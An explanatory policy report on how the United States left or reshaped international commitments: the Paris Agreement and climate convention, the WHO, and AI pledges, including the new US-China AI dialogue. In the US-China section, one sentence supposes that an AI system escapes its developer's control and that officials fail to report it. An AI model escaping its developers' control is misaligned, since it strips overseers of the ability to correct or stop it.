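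Private donors have covered the smaller bills. The United States normally pays about 22% of the core budget of the convention's secretariat. Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York, and other philanthropists have promised to cover that share. Philanthropies and universities also raise money so that American scientists can attend meetings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Carbon Brief calculates that the US government has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions to the panel, some $67 million. The government gave nothing in 2025. When the first Trump administration cut its contributions in 2017, other countries paid more, but by October 2025 the panel was warning of an "accelerating decline" in government funding.

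No donor has replaced the larger sums that the United States promised to poor countries. The administration canceled $4 billion in pledges to the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries, and gave up the US seat on the fund's board in January 2026. Countries that accepted climate obligations partly because they expected such help have lost this funding, which Bloomberg is unlikely to replace.

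### The conferences in Belém and Antalya

The 194 countries at COP30 declared that the Paris Agreement was working and that the move to cleaner energy could not be reversed. Brazil proposed a voluntary plan for moving away from fossil fuels, but the countries could not agree to include it in the final decision. A year later, the same dispute blocked the main agreement at COP31. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected the proposed "Antalya pact" because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. The conference, the longest COP to date, adopted many lesser decisions, and about 80 countries signed up to an electrification goal outside the negotiations.

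*'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) puts most of the blame on the EU. The article, written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally sides with developing countries, relies heavily on unnamed sources. By its account, the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition from fossil fuels. More than 100 developing countries did not support including the plan, and many would have accepted the pact without it.

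The American absence may have contributed. Sue Biniaz, a former US negotiator and one of the agreement's main legal architects, had said in January that the United States often acted as a broker and that the remaining parties might find it harder to agree. In 2023, under Biden, the United States had joined nearly 200 countries in a statement calling for a transition away from fossil fuels. But a delegation sent by Trump would hardly have helped negotiate another. Rachel Cleetus of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, told Gelles and Friedman that with this administration in power it was better for the United States to stay away. On that view, the change of government in Washington hurt the talks in Antalya, and US membership in the agreement would not have improved them.

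### A tenth of a degree

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a yearly comparison of countries' climate promises with what the Paris Agreement's goals require. It makes two main projections of warming by 2100, measured from preindustrial times. One assumes that governments carry out all their pledges, and the other that they continue with their current policies. These are the results of the last two reports, the first from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) and the second from an Associated Press story, ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground in fight* (2026):

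| | 2025 report | October 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| All pledges carried out | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C |
| Current policies continue | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |

UNEP attributed the worse result for pledges to the US withdrawal and to revised estimates of past emissions. The report's lead author, Anne Olhoff, said the change in US policy would probably add 0.1°C of warming by the end of the century.

While the United States was a party, UNEP counted its pledge as though the government would keep it. According to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer*, UNEP's 2025 report calculated that full implementation of the pledges would cut emissions in 2035 by 12–15% from their 2019 level, but by only 9–11% if the United States left. Removing the US pledge could not change the projection from current policies, which did not depend on it.

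Accounts of the 2025 estimate gave different causes for the same tenth of a degree. UNEP's summary tied it to the withdrawal. PBS's *Climate fighting efforts have barely moved the needle, UN report finds* blamed the administration's policies, such as repealing environmental rules and hindering green energy projects. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* named both, and added that the US government had asked UNEP to delete its data from the report, which UNEP refused to do.

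A country can leave the Paris Agreement and keep its climate laws, or stay in and repeal them, and its domestic policies affect emissions far more than the legal exit does. US emissions rose by 133 million tons in 2025, more than those of any other country and about 70% of the combined increase in all the countries where emissions grew. The United States was a party to the agreement for that entire year, which also suggests that the causes were domestic. UNEP attributed the increase to higher demand for electricity and a recovery in coal power. The administration promoted coal and obstructed renewables, so policy probably explains some of the increase, but demand for electricity might have grown under any president.

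The estimate of a tenth of a degree measures lost promises, and some of the promised cuts might never have happened, because Biden's pledge went beyond what American law was likely to deliver. He pledged to cut emissions to at least 50% below the 2005 level by 2030. When Congress passed a large package of clean energy subsidies in 2022, forecasters expected it to bring them to about 40% below. But the estimate also leaves out any effect of the American example on other governments, which could be larger and which nobody has a good way to measure.

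The withdrawal also accounts for a small part of the gap between governments' pledges and the Paris goal. Governments agreed in Paris to try to limit warming to 1.5°C, and the remaining pledges would allow about 1.1°C more than that. UNEP now considers it inevitable that warming will pass 1.5°C, at least temporarily, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). UNEP blames decades of insufficient action, which began long before Trump took office.

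### Leaving 66 bodies and the climate convention

On January 7, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum pulling the United States out of 66 international organizations and instruments, 31 of them UN entities. His administration called them "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful" (Farand, *US presidency*, International Bar Association, 2026). The list included the climate convention, the IPCC and 16 other bodies on climate, energy or nature. It also included organizations that work on counterterrorism, children's rights and sexual violence in war, and the International Law Commission, which drafted the Vienna Convention's rules on how states may leave treaties.

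Many of these bodies have no formal withdrawal process. Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part in the IPCC, so a government can leave only by ceasing to attend, nominate authors or pay. The United States had been doing that since early 2025. The memorandum allowed for such cases by defining withdrawal from a UN entity as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits.

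Lawyers disagreed about how much damage the memorandum would do. Edie Hofmeister, an adviser to the bar association's human rights committee, feared that governments with poor records would conclude that protecting rights was optional. Markus Beham, a professor of international law, thought it was too early to mourn international law or the UN, because the United States still uses the system when that suits its interests. Most of the organizations will keep operating, but those short of cash will have to do less unless other governments pay more.

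Because the convention is a treaty, leaving it did require a formal notice. Article 25 of the convention has the same two waiting periods as Article 28 of the Paris Agreement. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) records that the US gave notice on February 27, 2026 and that its withdrawal takes effect on February 27, 2027. The United States will then be the only UN member outside the convention. Trump acted without the Senate, and no court has settled whether the Senate can prevent such an exit. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and will take over in January, some weeks before the withdrawal takes effect, but Trump could veto any bill to stop it.

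The exit changes little in practice at first, because the administration had already stopped paying, attending and reporting. The United States broke an obligation under the convention when it failed to report its emissions in 2025, and after February 2027 it will no longer have that obligation. Researchers outside the government can estimate the country's carbon dioxide emissions fairly well as long as federal agencies keep publishing energy data. Other gases, and emissions from farming and land use, are much harder to estimate.

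### Why the next return would be harder

Only a party to the convention may join the Paris Agreement. In 2021 Biden needed only one document and 30 days to rejoin the agreement. A president who took office on January 20, 2029 would first have to rejoin the convention, which takes 90 days, and then the agreement, which takes another 30. If the United States had to wait for its return to the convention to take effect before applying to rejoin the agreement, it would be back in the agreement on May 20, 2029 at the earliest.

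That schedule assumes that the president could rely on the Senate's 1992 vote, as Galbraith argues. Joanna Depledge, a historian of the climate talks at Cambridge, thinks the Senate would have to vote again and that there is therefore "no way back". If opponents sued, Resources points out, the country's status might remain uncertain well into the next presidency. Other governments would then have to decide how much to offer for an American pledge that a court might undo. They will also have made decisions in the meantime without American negotiators, some of which a returning American government might dislike.

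Democrats in Antalya promised that the United States would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility", Volcovici (2026) reported for Reuters in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*. In 2015 Republican senators had similarly told Iran what a future president might do, although they wanted to discourage a deal. The Democrats' promise depends on winning the presidency in 2028, and a Republican elected in 2032 could leave again on a year's notice. Depledge considers membership less important than what a president does at home. A president could follow the agreement's rules, or cut emissions faster than they require, without rejoining.

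## The World Health Organization: notices of withdrawal in 2020 and 2025

Unlike the Paris Agreement, the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN agency that coordinates responses to epidemics, has no withdrawal clause. The United States can leave only because Congress reserved a right to do so in 1948. President Donald Trump has given notice under that right twice, in 2020 and 2025. President Joe Biden canceled the first notice before it took effect. The second ran for the full one-year notice period, and the US government says it ended US membership on January 22, 2026. The WHO's other members have not accepted this, because the United States has not paid its dues.

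### The right Congress reserved in 1948

The WHO's founders left out a withdrawal clause on purpose. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, has reminded members that the founders wanted the organization to be universal because the struggle against disease was worldwide (Fletcher, *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO*, 2026).

Congress would not join on those terms. In a joint resolution of June 14, 1948, the U.S. Congress authorized membership but reserved a right to withdraw on one year's notice, provided that US financial obligations "shall be met in full for the Organization's current fiscal year". President Harry Truman accepted the WHO's constitution subject to that provision, and the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of all members, unanimously approved his acceptance. No other member has such a right, according to Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn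 from the World Health Organization?*

The condition about money came from the Senate. Arthur Vandenberg, who chaired its Foreign Relations Committee, explained at a hearing in 1947 that the United States would pay for the year in which it left, "so that we do not abruptly upset their financial arrangements."

The resolution gives the right to withdraw to "the United States" without specifying whether the president may use it alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* notes that courts might refuse to decide the question. Trump did not ask for Congress's approval either time. Under Harold Koh's mirror principle, he would have needed it because Congress had authorized the country to join.

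### How the 2020 election stopped the first withdrawal

Trump suspended payments to the WHO in April 2020, announced on May 29 that the United States would leave, and gave notice on July 6. The withdrawal would have taken effect on July 6, 2021. He lost the election in November, and on January 20, 2021, with 167 days of the notice period left, Biden sent the UN secretary-general a letter retracting the notice. The letter is in *Biden Administration Reengages with International Institutions and Agreements*. The United States was still a member, so it did not have to rejoin.

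To complete a withdrawal within his first term, Trump would have had to give notice by January 20, 2020. The WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency ten days later, so a withdrawal over the pandemic could take effect only if Trump won a second term or his successor agreed with him. Reactions to Biden's letter divided along party lines, which suggested that the next Republican president might try again.

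Trump ordered a new withdrawal from the World Health Organization on the first day of his second term. His order also revoked Biden's letter retracting the 2020 notice, which might have let him argue that the notice was back in force and that its one-year period had long since ended. Instead, the government gave a new notice on January 22, 2025, and the UN circulated it with an effective date one year later. This time no presidential election fell within the notice period, and Trump still had three years left in office when it ended.

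The one-year notice period did little to make the departure orderly. The United States was still a member and, according to the Geneva news site Health Policy Watch, kept its seat on the WHO's 34-person Executive Board. But the order that started the withdrawal also required officials to pause all funding and recall American staff.

### COVID-19, China and the cost of membership

In *Executive Order 14155* (2025), Trump accused the WHO of mishandling COVID-19 and other crises, failing to reform, giving in to political pressure from member states, and charging the United States too much. When the one-year notice period ended, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said more specifically that the WHO had declared an emergency too late, praised China despite evidence that China was suppressing information, and been slow to acknowledge that the virus spread through the air. HHS also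 objected that a WHO report on the pandemic's origins had rejected the possibility that scientists created the virus, even though China had withheld data.

The WHO replied on January 24, 2026, that it had asked China for more information immediately after receiving the first reports on December 31, 2019. When it declared an emergency on January 30, 2020, there were fewer than 100 known cases and no deaths outside China. It added that it had never recommended lockdowns, mask mandates or vaccine mandates, and that such decisions belonged to governments.

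This is a good answer to the complaint about timing, since governments outside China still had time to act after the declaration. The WHO did not respond to the complaint about airborne spread. Peter Singer, a former adviser to Tedros, has written that the organization's decisions on the origins and transmission of the virus seem to have reduced trust in it, even where they were scientifically defensible.

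The complaint about cost is weaker. Trump asserted in his order that China "contributes nearly 90% less" than the United States despite its larger population. That cannot be true of dues alone, which the WHO bases on each country's wealth and population. The United States owed 22% of the total and China about 15%, according to Healio's *Trump signs order withdrawing US from WHO, ‘endangering health everywhere’* (2025). His figure presumably also included voluntary contributions. According to HHS's *Fact Sheet* (2026), US dues averaged about $111 million a year and voluntary contributions about $570 million. Trump could therefore have cut more than four-fifths of the spending without leaving.

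The withdrawal may also have worked against the aim of reducing China's influence. China now pays the largest dues, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026), and it has a candidate to succeed Tedros in 2027. Tom Frieden, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), argued that leaving "gives the U.S. less say and less warning." The administration called the WHO "beyond repair" in a joint statement by HHS and the State Department. If that were right, having less say in it would matter less, but having less warning would still be harmful.

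### Whether the unpaid dues keep the United States in

In January 2026, the WHO said the United States owed it $260.6 million, half for 2024 and half for 2025. Later reports put the debt at about $280 million, while Just Security gave a much lower figure of at least $133 million. Part of the debt predated Trump's second term, because the United States often pays its UN dues late and the Biden administration had left office without paying for 2024.

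The State Department said it would make no payment before leaving, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. HHS considers the legal process complete, but Tedros maintains that the withdrawal depends on payment. He asked the members whether payment is a condition of leaving and which year is the "current fiscal year".

Just Security argues that payment is a condition of withdrawal, because the text attaches it to the right to withdraw and Vandenberg wanted to spare the WHO a sudden loss of money. The Congressional Research Service also reads the resolution as requiring payment before a withdrawal takes effect. One could read the clause as a promise to pay, in which case the United States has left and still owes the money. But "provided" normally introduces a condition, so the WHO seems to have the better argument.

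It is less clear how much the United States would have to pay. Just Security found no discussion from the 1940s of how to calculate the sum, but suggests that it should cover at least everything owed through 2025, the year of the notice. Vandenberg's remark refers to the year of leaving, so the United States could also owe dues for 2026, because the notice period ended three weeks into that year.

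The WHO's members have avoided arguing openly about the US withdrawal. In February 2026 the Executive Board stayed silent on it, according to Priti, who writes a newsletter on global health politics. In May a committee of the World Health Assembly agreed, by consensus and without debate, to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the United States had still not paid its 2024 and 2025 dues. The same resolution covered nine developing countries that were behind on their dues.

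Suspending the United States' voting rights has little practical effect on a government that has stopped attending, but it treats the country as a member, since only members have voting rights. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* quotes Gian Luca Burci, the WHO's former legal counsel, who called the decision "consequential" because it implied that the WHO had not accepted the withdrawal. The WHO also refused to hand over the American flag that had flown at its headquarters, saying it had not approved the exit. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promised to get the flag back.

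In practice the United States has left. It has stopped all funding, recalled its staff, and suspended or ended hundreds of joint activities. However, CDC scientists took part in the WHO's 2025 consultation on the composition of the seasonal flu vaccine, and a senior HHS official said such limited participation might continue in 2026.

### Argentina and the Soviet precedent

Some members have tried to leave without having reserved the right to do so. In 1949 and 1950 the Soviet Union, Ukraine, Belorussia, Bulgaria, Romania, Albania and Czechoslovakia announced that they no longer considered themselves members. The WHO refused to accept this and listed them as "inactive". When they wanted to return a few years later, the Assembly asked for only a token payment for the missing years and did not make them join again.

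Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced the country's withdrawal from the WHO in February 2025, about two weeks after Trump's order. According to Think Global Health, Argentina argued that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty that has no exit procedure if it gives reasonable notice. That argument nearly reverses the convention, which presumes that a state may not leave such a treaty, and the WHO's founders deliberately left out a withdrawal clause. The American condition also weakens Argentina's case, because Congress would have had little reason to reserve a right that every member already had.

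At the Assembly in May 2026, Paraguay proposed recognizing Argentina's exit, while a group led by Norway wanted to leave its status vague. The compromise text took note of Argentina's notice and added that "it is not considered that any further action at this stage is desirable". The Assembly had used exactly the same words about the Soviet bloc in 1950, according to BSS's *WHO members note Argentina's withdrawal letter*.

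Observers disagreed about whether the World Health Assembly had recognized Argentina's withdrawal. *Making Argentina Less Safe* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law center at Harvard, reports that the Assembly "formally acknowledged" it. Sassmannshausen's *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO* (2026) interprets the decision as a refusal to recognize the withdrawal. The second interpretation fits the wording better, since members can note a letter without agreeing that it had any legal effect. Burci expects the UN to keep listing Argentina and the United States as members.

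Argentina's departure cost the WHO only about $4.1 million a year in dues, and Argentina has remained in the Pan American Health Organization, the regional body. Israel told the Executive Board in February 2026 that it too faced public pressure to leave, according to Health Policy Watch's *Days After US Leaves WHO, Israel Warns it Faces Pressure to Withdraw*. The American exit has not set off a large wave of departures, but Argentina did follow it. No country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement.

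### Budget and staff cuts

The United States had provided about a fifth of the WHO's operating budget. The WHO cut its planned base budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and in January 2026 it was still about $1 billion short of the reduced budget. *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, says the WHO merged the 76 departments at its headquarters into 34. It also cites internal documents obtained by Reuters showing that the WHO had 9,401 staff in early 2025 and lost 2,371 of them, about a quarter, through layoffs and voluntary departures.

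Other governments also cut their contributions, but the US contribution was large enough to account for most of the reduction. At the average rates HHS gives, the United States would have paid about $1.36 billion over two years, more than the $1.1 billion cut in the base budget. Some of the US money would have gone to polio eradication and emergencies, which the WHO budgets separately.

The WHO asked its members to raise their dues by 20%, which several of them disliked, according to Third World Network. Just Security's figures for the American assessment, which rose from $65 million in 2025 to over $77 million in 2026, suggest that an increase of about that size went through. China promised an extra $500 million over five years. Neither comes close to replacing the American money:

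| Source of money | Approximate amount per year |
|---|---|
| Average US dues | $111 million |
| Average US voluntary contributions | $570 million |
| 20% increase in all other members' dues | $90 million |
| China's pledge, spread evenly over five years | $100 million |

The estimate for other members' dues assumes that they pay 78% of the pre-increase total of $578 million. China's money may also be slow to arrive. Newtalk reported in October 2026, 17 months after the pledge, that nobody had found a record of any payment. Like other Taiwanese media, Newtalk has reasons to be skeptical of Beijing, but The Star also found that China's voluntary contributions remained low in 2025.

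The United States has instead put some of its health spending into direct agreements with other governments. By January 2026 it had signed about 15, mostly with African countries and worth an estimated $16 billion. These agreements give the United States more control over its money, but they do not fund the WHO's work in countries without one.

### The Pandemic Agreement without the United States

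Trump's order also told the secretary of state to stop negotiating the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a treaty meant to improve the response to future pandemics. The other members adopted it later in 2025 without the United States. It still needed ratification to take effect, and in January 2026 members were negotiating an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and access to the vaccines, drugs and tests developed from them.

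In July 2025 the United States also rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on international disease threats. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) argued that the amendments would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions.

The adoption of the Pandemic Agreement shows that countries can complete negotiations on a global agreement after losing their largest funder. The success was limited because members had left the difficult question of sharing pathogens and vaccines for the annex. The United States gave up its influence over the terms, which may make it harder for a later administration to join.

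### How a later president could return

The United States' refusal to pay its dues could make it easier for a later president to reverse Trump's decision. A president who took office in January 2029 could accept the WHO's view that the country never left and send delegates back. If the United States had paid, its withdrawal would probably have been valid, and the new president would have had to rejoin.

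If the United States paid nothing for 2024 through 2028, that president would face a debt of about $650 million at the 2025 rate, and the increase in dues would make it larger. The WHO often lets members that are behind on their dues regain their votes by agreeing to a repayment plan, and the Soviet-bloc states paid very little. Members might be less generous to the United States because forgiving so large a debt would cause a bigger budget shortfall.

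If the WHO did recognize the withdrawal, a later administration might be able to rejoin under the 1948 resolution, much as Galbraith proposes for treaties that the Senate has already approved. Terrell (2026), in *Congress Wants to Make America's WHO Exit Permanent*, an article in a conservative magazine, urges Congress to prevent a future administration from restoring membership. Congress could try to do so by repealing the 1948 resolution, though a later Congress could pass a new one.

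## US commitments on AI after the change of government in 2025

In 2023 and 2024, President Joe Biden's administration joined several declarations on artificial intelligence, signed one treaty and reached an understanding with China. All but the treaty were political commitments, which a president can drop without the kind of formal notice the United States gave when it left the WHO. President Donald Trump's administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn from any of them. It ignored some and reshaped others, and in 2026 it started talks with China much like the ones it had let lapse.

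| Commitment | Legal form | Formal step needed to drop it | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Political commitment | None | Not renounced, but largely ignored |
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Political commitment | None | Apparently still in place, without much US support for newer texts |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on AI, 2024 | Nonbinding resolutions | None | US opposition to later UN work on AI |
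| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Treaty, signed but not ratified | A clear statement that the country will not join | Unratified, and apparently not "unsigned" |
| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Political commitment | None | Kept under a new name with a narrower purpose |
| Understanding with China on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Political commitment with no joint text | None | Neither withdrawn nor clearly reaffirmed |

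### Promises with nothing to withdraw from

The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit Britain hosted in November 2023. They agreed that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, and they resolved to study the risks together and keep meeting. The declaration did not require any government to pass a law or restrict a company. The declaration on military AI, which the United States drafted, was more specific. Governments that endorsed it agreed to review the legality of AI weapons, train the people who use them and make sure they could shut off a system that behaved in unintended ways. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024.

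The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed that day. The convention requires members to ensure their use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It mostly leaves out national security and lets each country choose how to deal with private companies, so it would have required fairly little of the United States even after ratification.

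Trump could "unsign" the convention with an announcement, as he did with the Arms Trade Treaty in his first term, but he seems not to have done so. His administration has shown no interest in ratifying it, so the signature has little practical value. A later president could still build on it.

The other promises have no depositary to notify, so their end may not have a clear date, as the US withdrawal from the INF Treaty did. Observers have to judge whether the United States still stands by the Bletchley Declaration from what officials say, what they fund, which meetings they attend and how they vote. These signs can conflict, and two reasonable observers could disagree by a year or more about when a promise ended, or about whether it ended at all.

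### The safety institute becomes a standards center

The safety institutes are an example of conflicting signs. Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department to test advanced models and develop ways to measure their risks. In November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election, the institute hosted the first meeting of an international network of similar bodies. The network's ten members, nine countries and the European Union, planned to share research and make their tests more consistent.

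On his first day in office Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center would still test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people build biological weapons or attack computer networks. It would also examine foreign AI systems for security threats and defend American companies against foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

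That last task fits badly with a network meant to bring countries' approaches closer together. Even so, the United States stayed in the network, and in the fall of 2025 it made broader technology deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea that included cooperation between the center and its counterparts in those countries.

The partners made it easier for the Americans to stay by removing "safety" from the network's name. Britain had already renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The change was probably good for anyone who mainly cared about testing, since the technical work could continue with the country that has most of the leading AI companies, but it was worse for governments that had hoped the network would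 lead to common rules.

### Paris, New Delhi and the United Nations

The United States refused to sign the closing statement of the next major summit, held in Paris in February 2025. About 60 governments, including China's, supported it. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and he objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American companies. He also warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments.

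The United States had never promised to sign the Paris statement, although its refusal was widely seen as a break with Biden's policy and did mark a change in tone. The statement also contained less about catastrophic risks than the Bletchley Declaration. Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, also refused to sign, partly because the statement did not deal adequately with national security. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and wanted more attention to the risks of powerful AI. A government that still took the Bletchley Declaration seriously could therefore have had reasons not to sign.

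The administration explained its position more fully in its AI strategy of July 2025. It complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct, and that China was trying to shape their standards. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI outright. Yet the United States joined China and dozens of other countries in endorsing that summit's declaration, which relied on voluntary cooperation. The administration seems to object less to signing statements than to anything that might lead to international regulation.

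The United States' record at the UN fits this reading. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote. The United States and China also co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI that year, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In February 2026, however, UN members approved the appointment of a scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and one other country voting against it.

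At the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026, Trump promised to encourage AI rather than rein it in, according to *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026). *Trump* (Clark, 2026), an article for the conservative site RedState, adds that he rejected "globalist" control over it. None of this violated the 2024 resolutions, which were not binding, but a government that had relied on them to predict American policy would have been wrong within a year.

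### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden's understanding with China was the least formal of these commitments. He met President Xi Jinping in Lima on November 16, 2024, eleven days after the election, and the White House reported their agreement that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. The leaders did not sign anything, but each government published its own summary of the meeting, and China's made the same point, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

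Two months earlier, a summit on military AI in Seoul had adopted a nonbinding document that called for human control over all actions concerning nuclear weapons. China took part but did not sign, as AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. The Lima wording was narrower because it covered only the decision to use the weapons. Under it, an AI system could detect an apparent attack, judge how serious it was and recommend a response, as long as a person made the final choice.

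Trump's administration does not seem to have disowned the understanding. Keeping it requires no action, because the US had already promised in a 2022 policy document to keep a human "in the loop" on nuclear decisions. It is also nearly impossible to verify, since neither country will let the other inspect its nuclear command software. Its survival therefore depends almost entirely on both governments continuing to support it. They probably will, because no president or general secretary has an obvious reason to hand nuclear decisions to a machine.

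Outside experts still wanted Trump to repeat the 2024 promise to keep nuclear launch decisions under human control. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), published before Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, argued that the 2024 statement had been useful because it reduced concern that major powers might automate launch decisions and showed that they could agree on the subject. CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, wanted Trump to reaffirm human control and then have lower-level experts discuss AI in nuclear operations. The perceived need for a new president to repeat the promise 18 months later suggests that it was not secure.

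Trump had an obvious occasion to address AI and human control when he met Xi and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, but Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) of their joint declaration mentions neither. The declaration repeats an older formula, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and commits the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the nuclear statement "positive" but wanted action on disarmament. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply.

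The omission reveals little about the three governments' positions. Russia was not part of the Lima understanding, so a three-way text was not the natural place to renew it, and the declaration had only four short points. The omission fits equally well with all three governments taking human control for granted or with one of them not wanting to be held to it, and an outsider has no good way to tell which is right.

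### Trump's own talks with China

Trump's administration changed direction on the wider dangers of AI during its term. Biden's government had held a formal meeting on AI with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024, but Trump did not continue those talks at first. According to CNAS, China raised AI as a possible area of cooperation when Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, but the two sides did not discuss it in depth and had held no follow-up talks by May 2026.

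The May 2026 summit in Beijing put AI back on the agenda but settled little. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments published at Stanford, calls the promise of the new channels for dialogue uncertain. One contributor, the sociologist Junmin Wang, saw no major breakthroughs in science and technology.

In September the US and China discussed AI during a round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry called this their first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), though it was the first only under that trade mechanism. Xi then visited Washington and said at the White House that AI should always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) of his remarks. The two leaders agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating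 about AI incidents.

The incident channel goes further than the talks in Geneva did, and some have compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each government would have to report. If an AI system escaped its developer's control in one country, officials there might well decide not to report it because it was too embarrassing or too useful to a rival, and the published terms would not stop them.

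The two governments described the agreement in different words. Trump wants Americans to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, and on September 29 he signed an executive order to replace the old term, according to the White House. Stanciuc (2026), in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'*, notes that the order binds only government agencies. The White House said that China had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The difference is trivial for now, but it could matter more if the two governments disagreed over what they had promised, because researchers usually use "superintelligence" only for AI far more capable than people.

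Trump's vocabulary also makes his views harder to interpret. In early November he declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence", according to *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (Previty, 2026), an article on a celebrity news site. Given how he uses the term, he was most likely endorsing the AI industry in general, and the remark does not show that he has a position on building machines that surpass human beings.

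Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led much of the work with China, has been more cautious. In a speech on November 10, covered in the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command of this technology". A Biden administration official could have said much of this, and some of it is close to what the countries at Bletchley agreed.

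Trump moved in the same direction, at least in what he said. In September he had agreed to the alert channel but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said they agreed that guardrails were a good thing, but he did not say what the guardrails would be. Nothing in the published results of either meeting would slow the development of advanced AI or require a company to do anything.

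It is uncertain why the administration changed course. Bessent says that growing AI capabilities create new risks for the United States and China to manage. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators prefer the explanation that Washington feared it was losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. That explanation flatters Beijing, so it warrants some skepticism. The partnerships do show that China was pursuing its own AI diplomacy before the United States had settled its position.

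The new dialogue may be fragile even under Trump. Its next session was due in November, and there seems to be no public report that it took place. It also grew out of trade negotiations, and the current trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who see new American restrictions on AI chips as a threat to the improved relationship. If the truce fails, the officials who are supposed to discuss AI incidents will also be handling the dispute over tariffs and chips.

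The two leaders also made little effort to present the arrangement as something that would outlast them. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes Trump assuring Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's successor will inherit a dialogue and a communication channel that no treaty or statute requires anyone to keep open.

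## What studies of treaty exit find about new governments and the cost of leaving

The ABM Treaty, the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris Agreement are famous partly because presidents left them. Agreements that survive a change of government rarely make news, so a list of famous exits cannot show how often agreements survive. If a new president inherited a thousand agreements and left five, nearly everything written about how the president treated them would be about those five.

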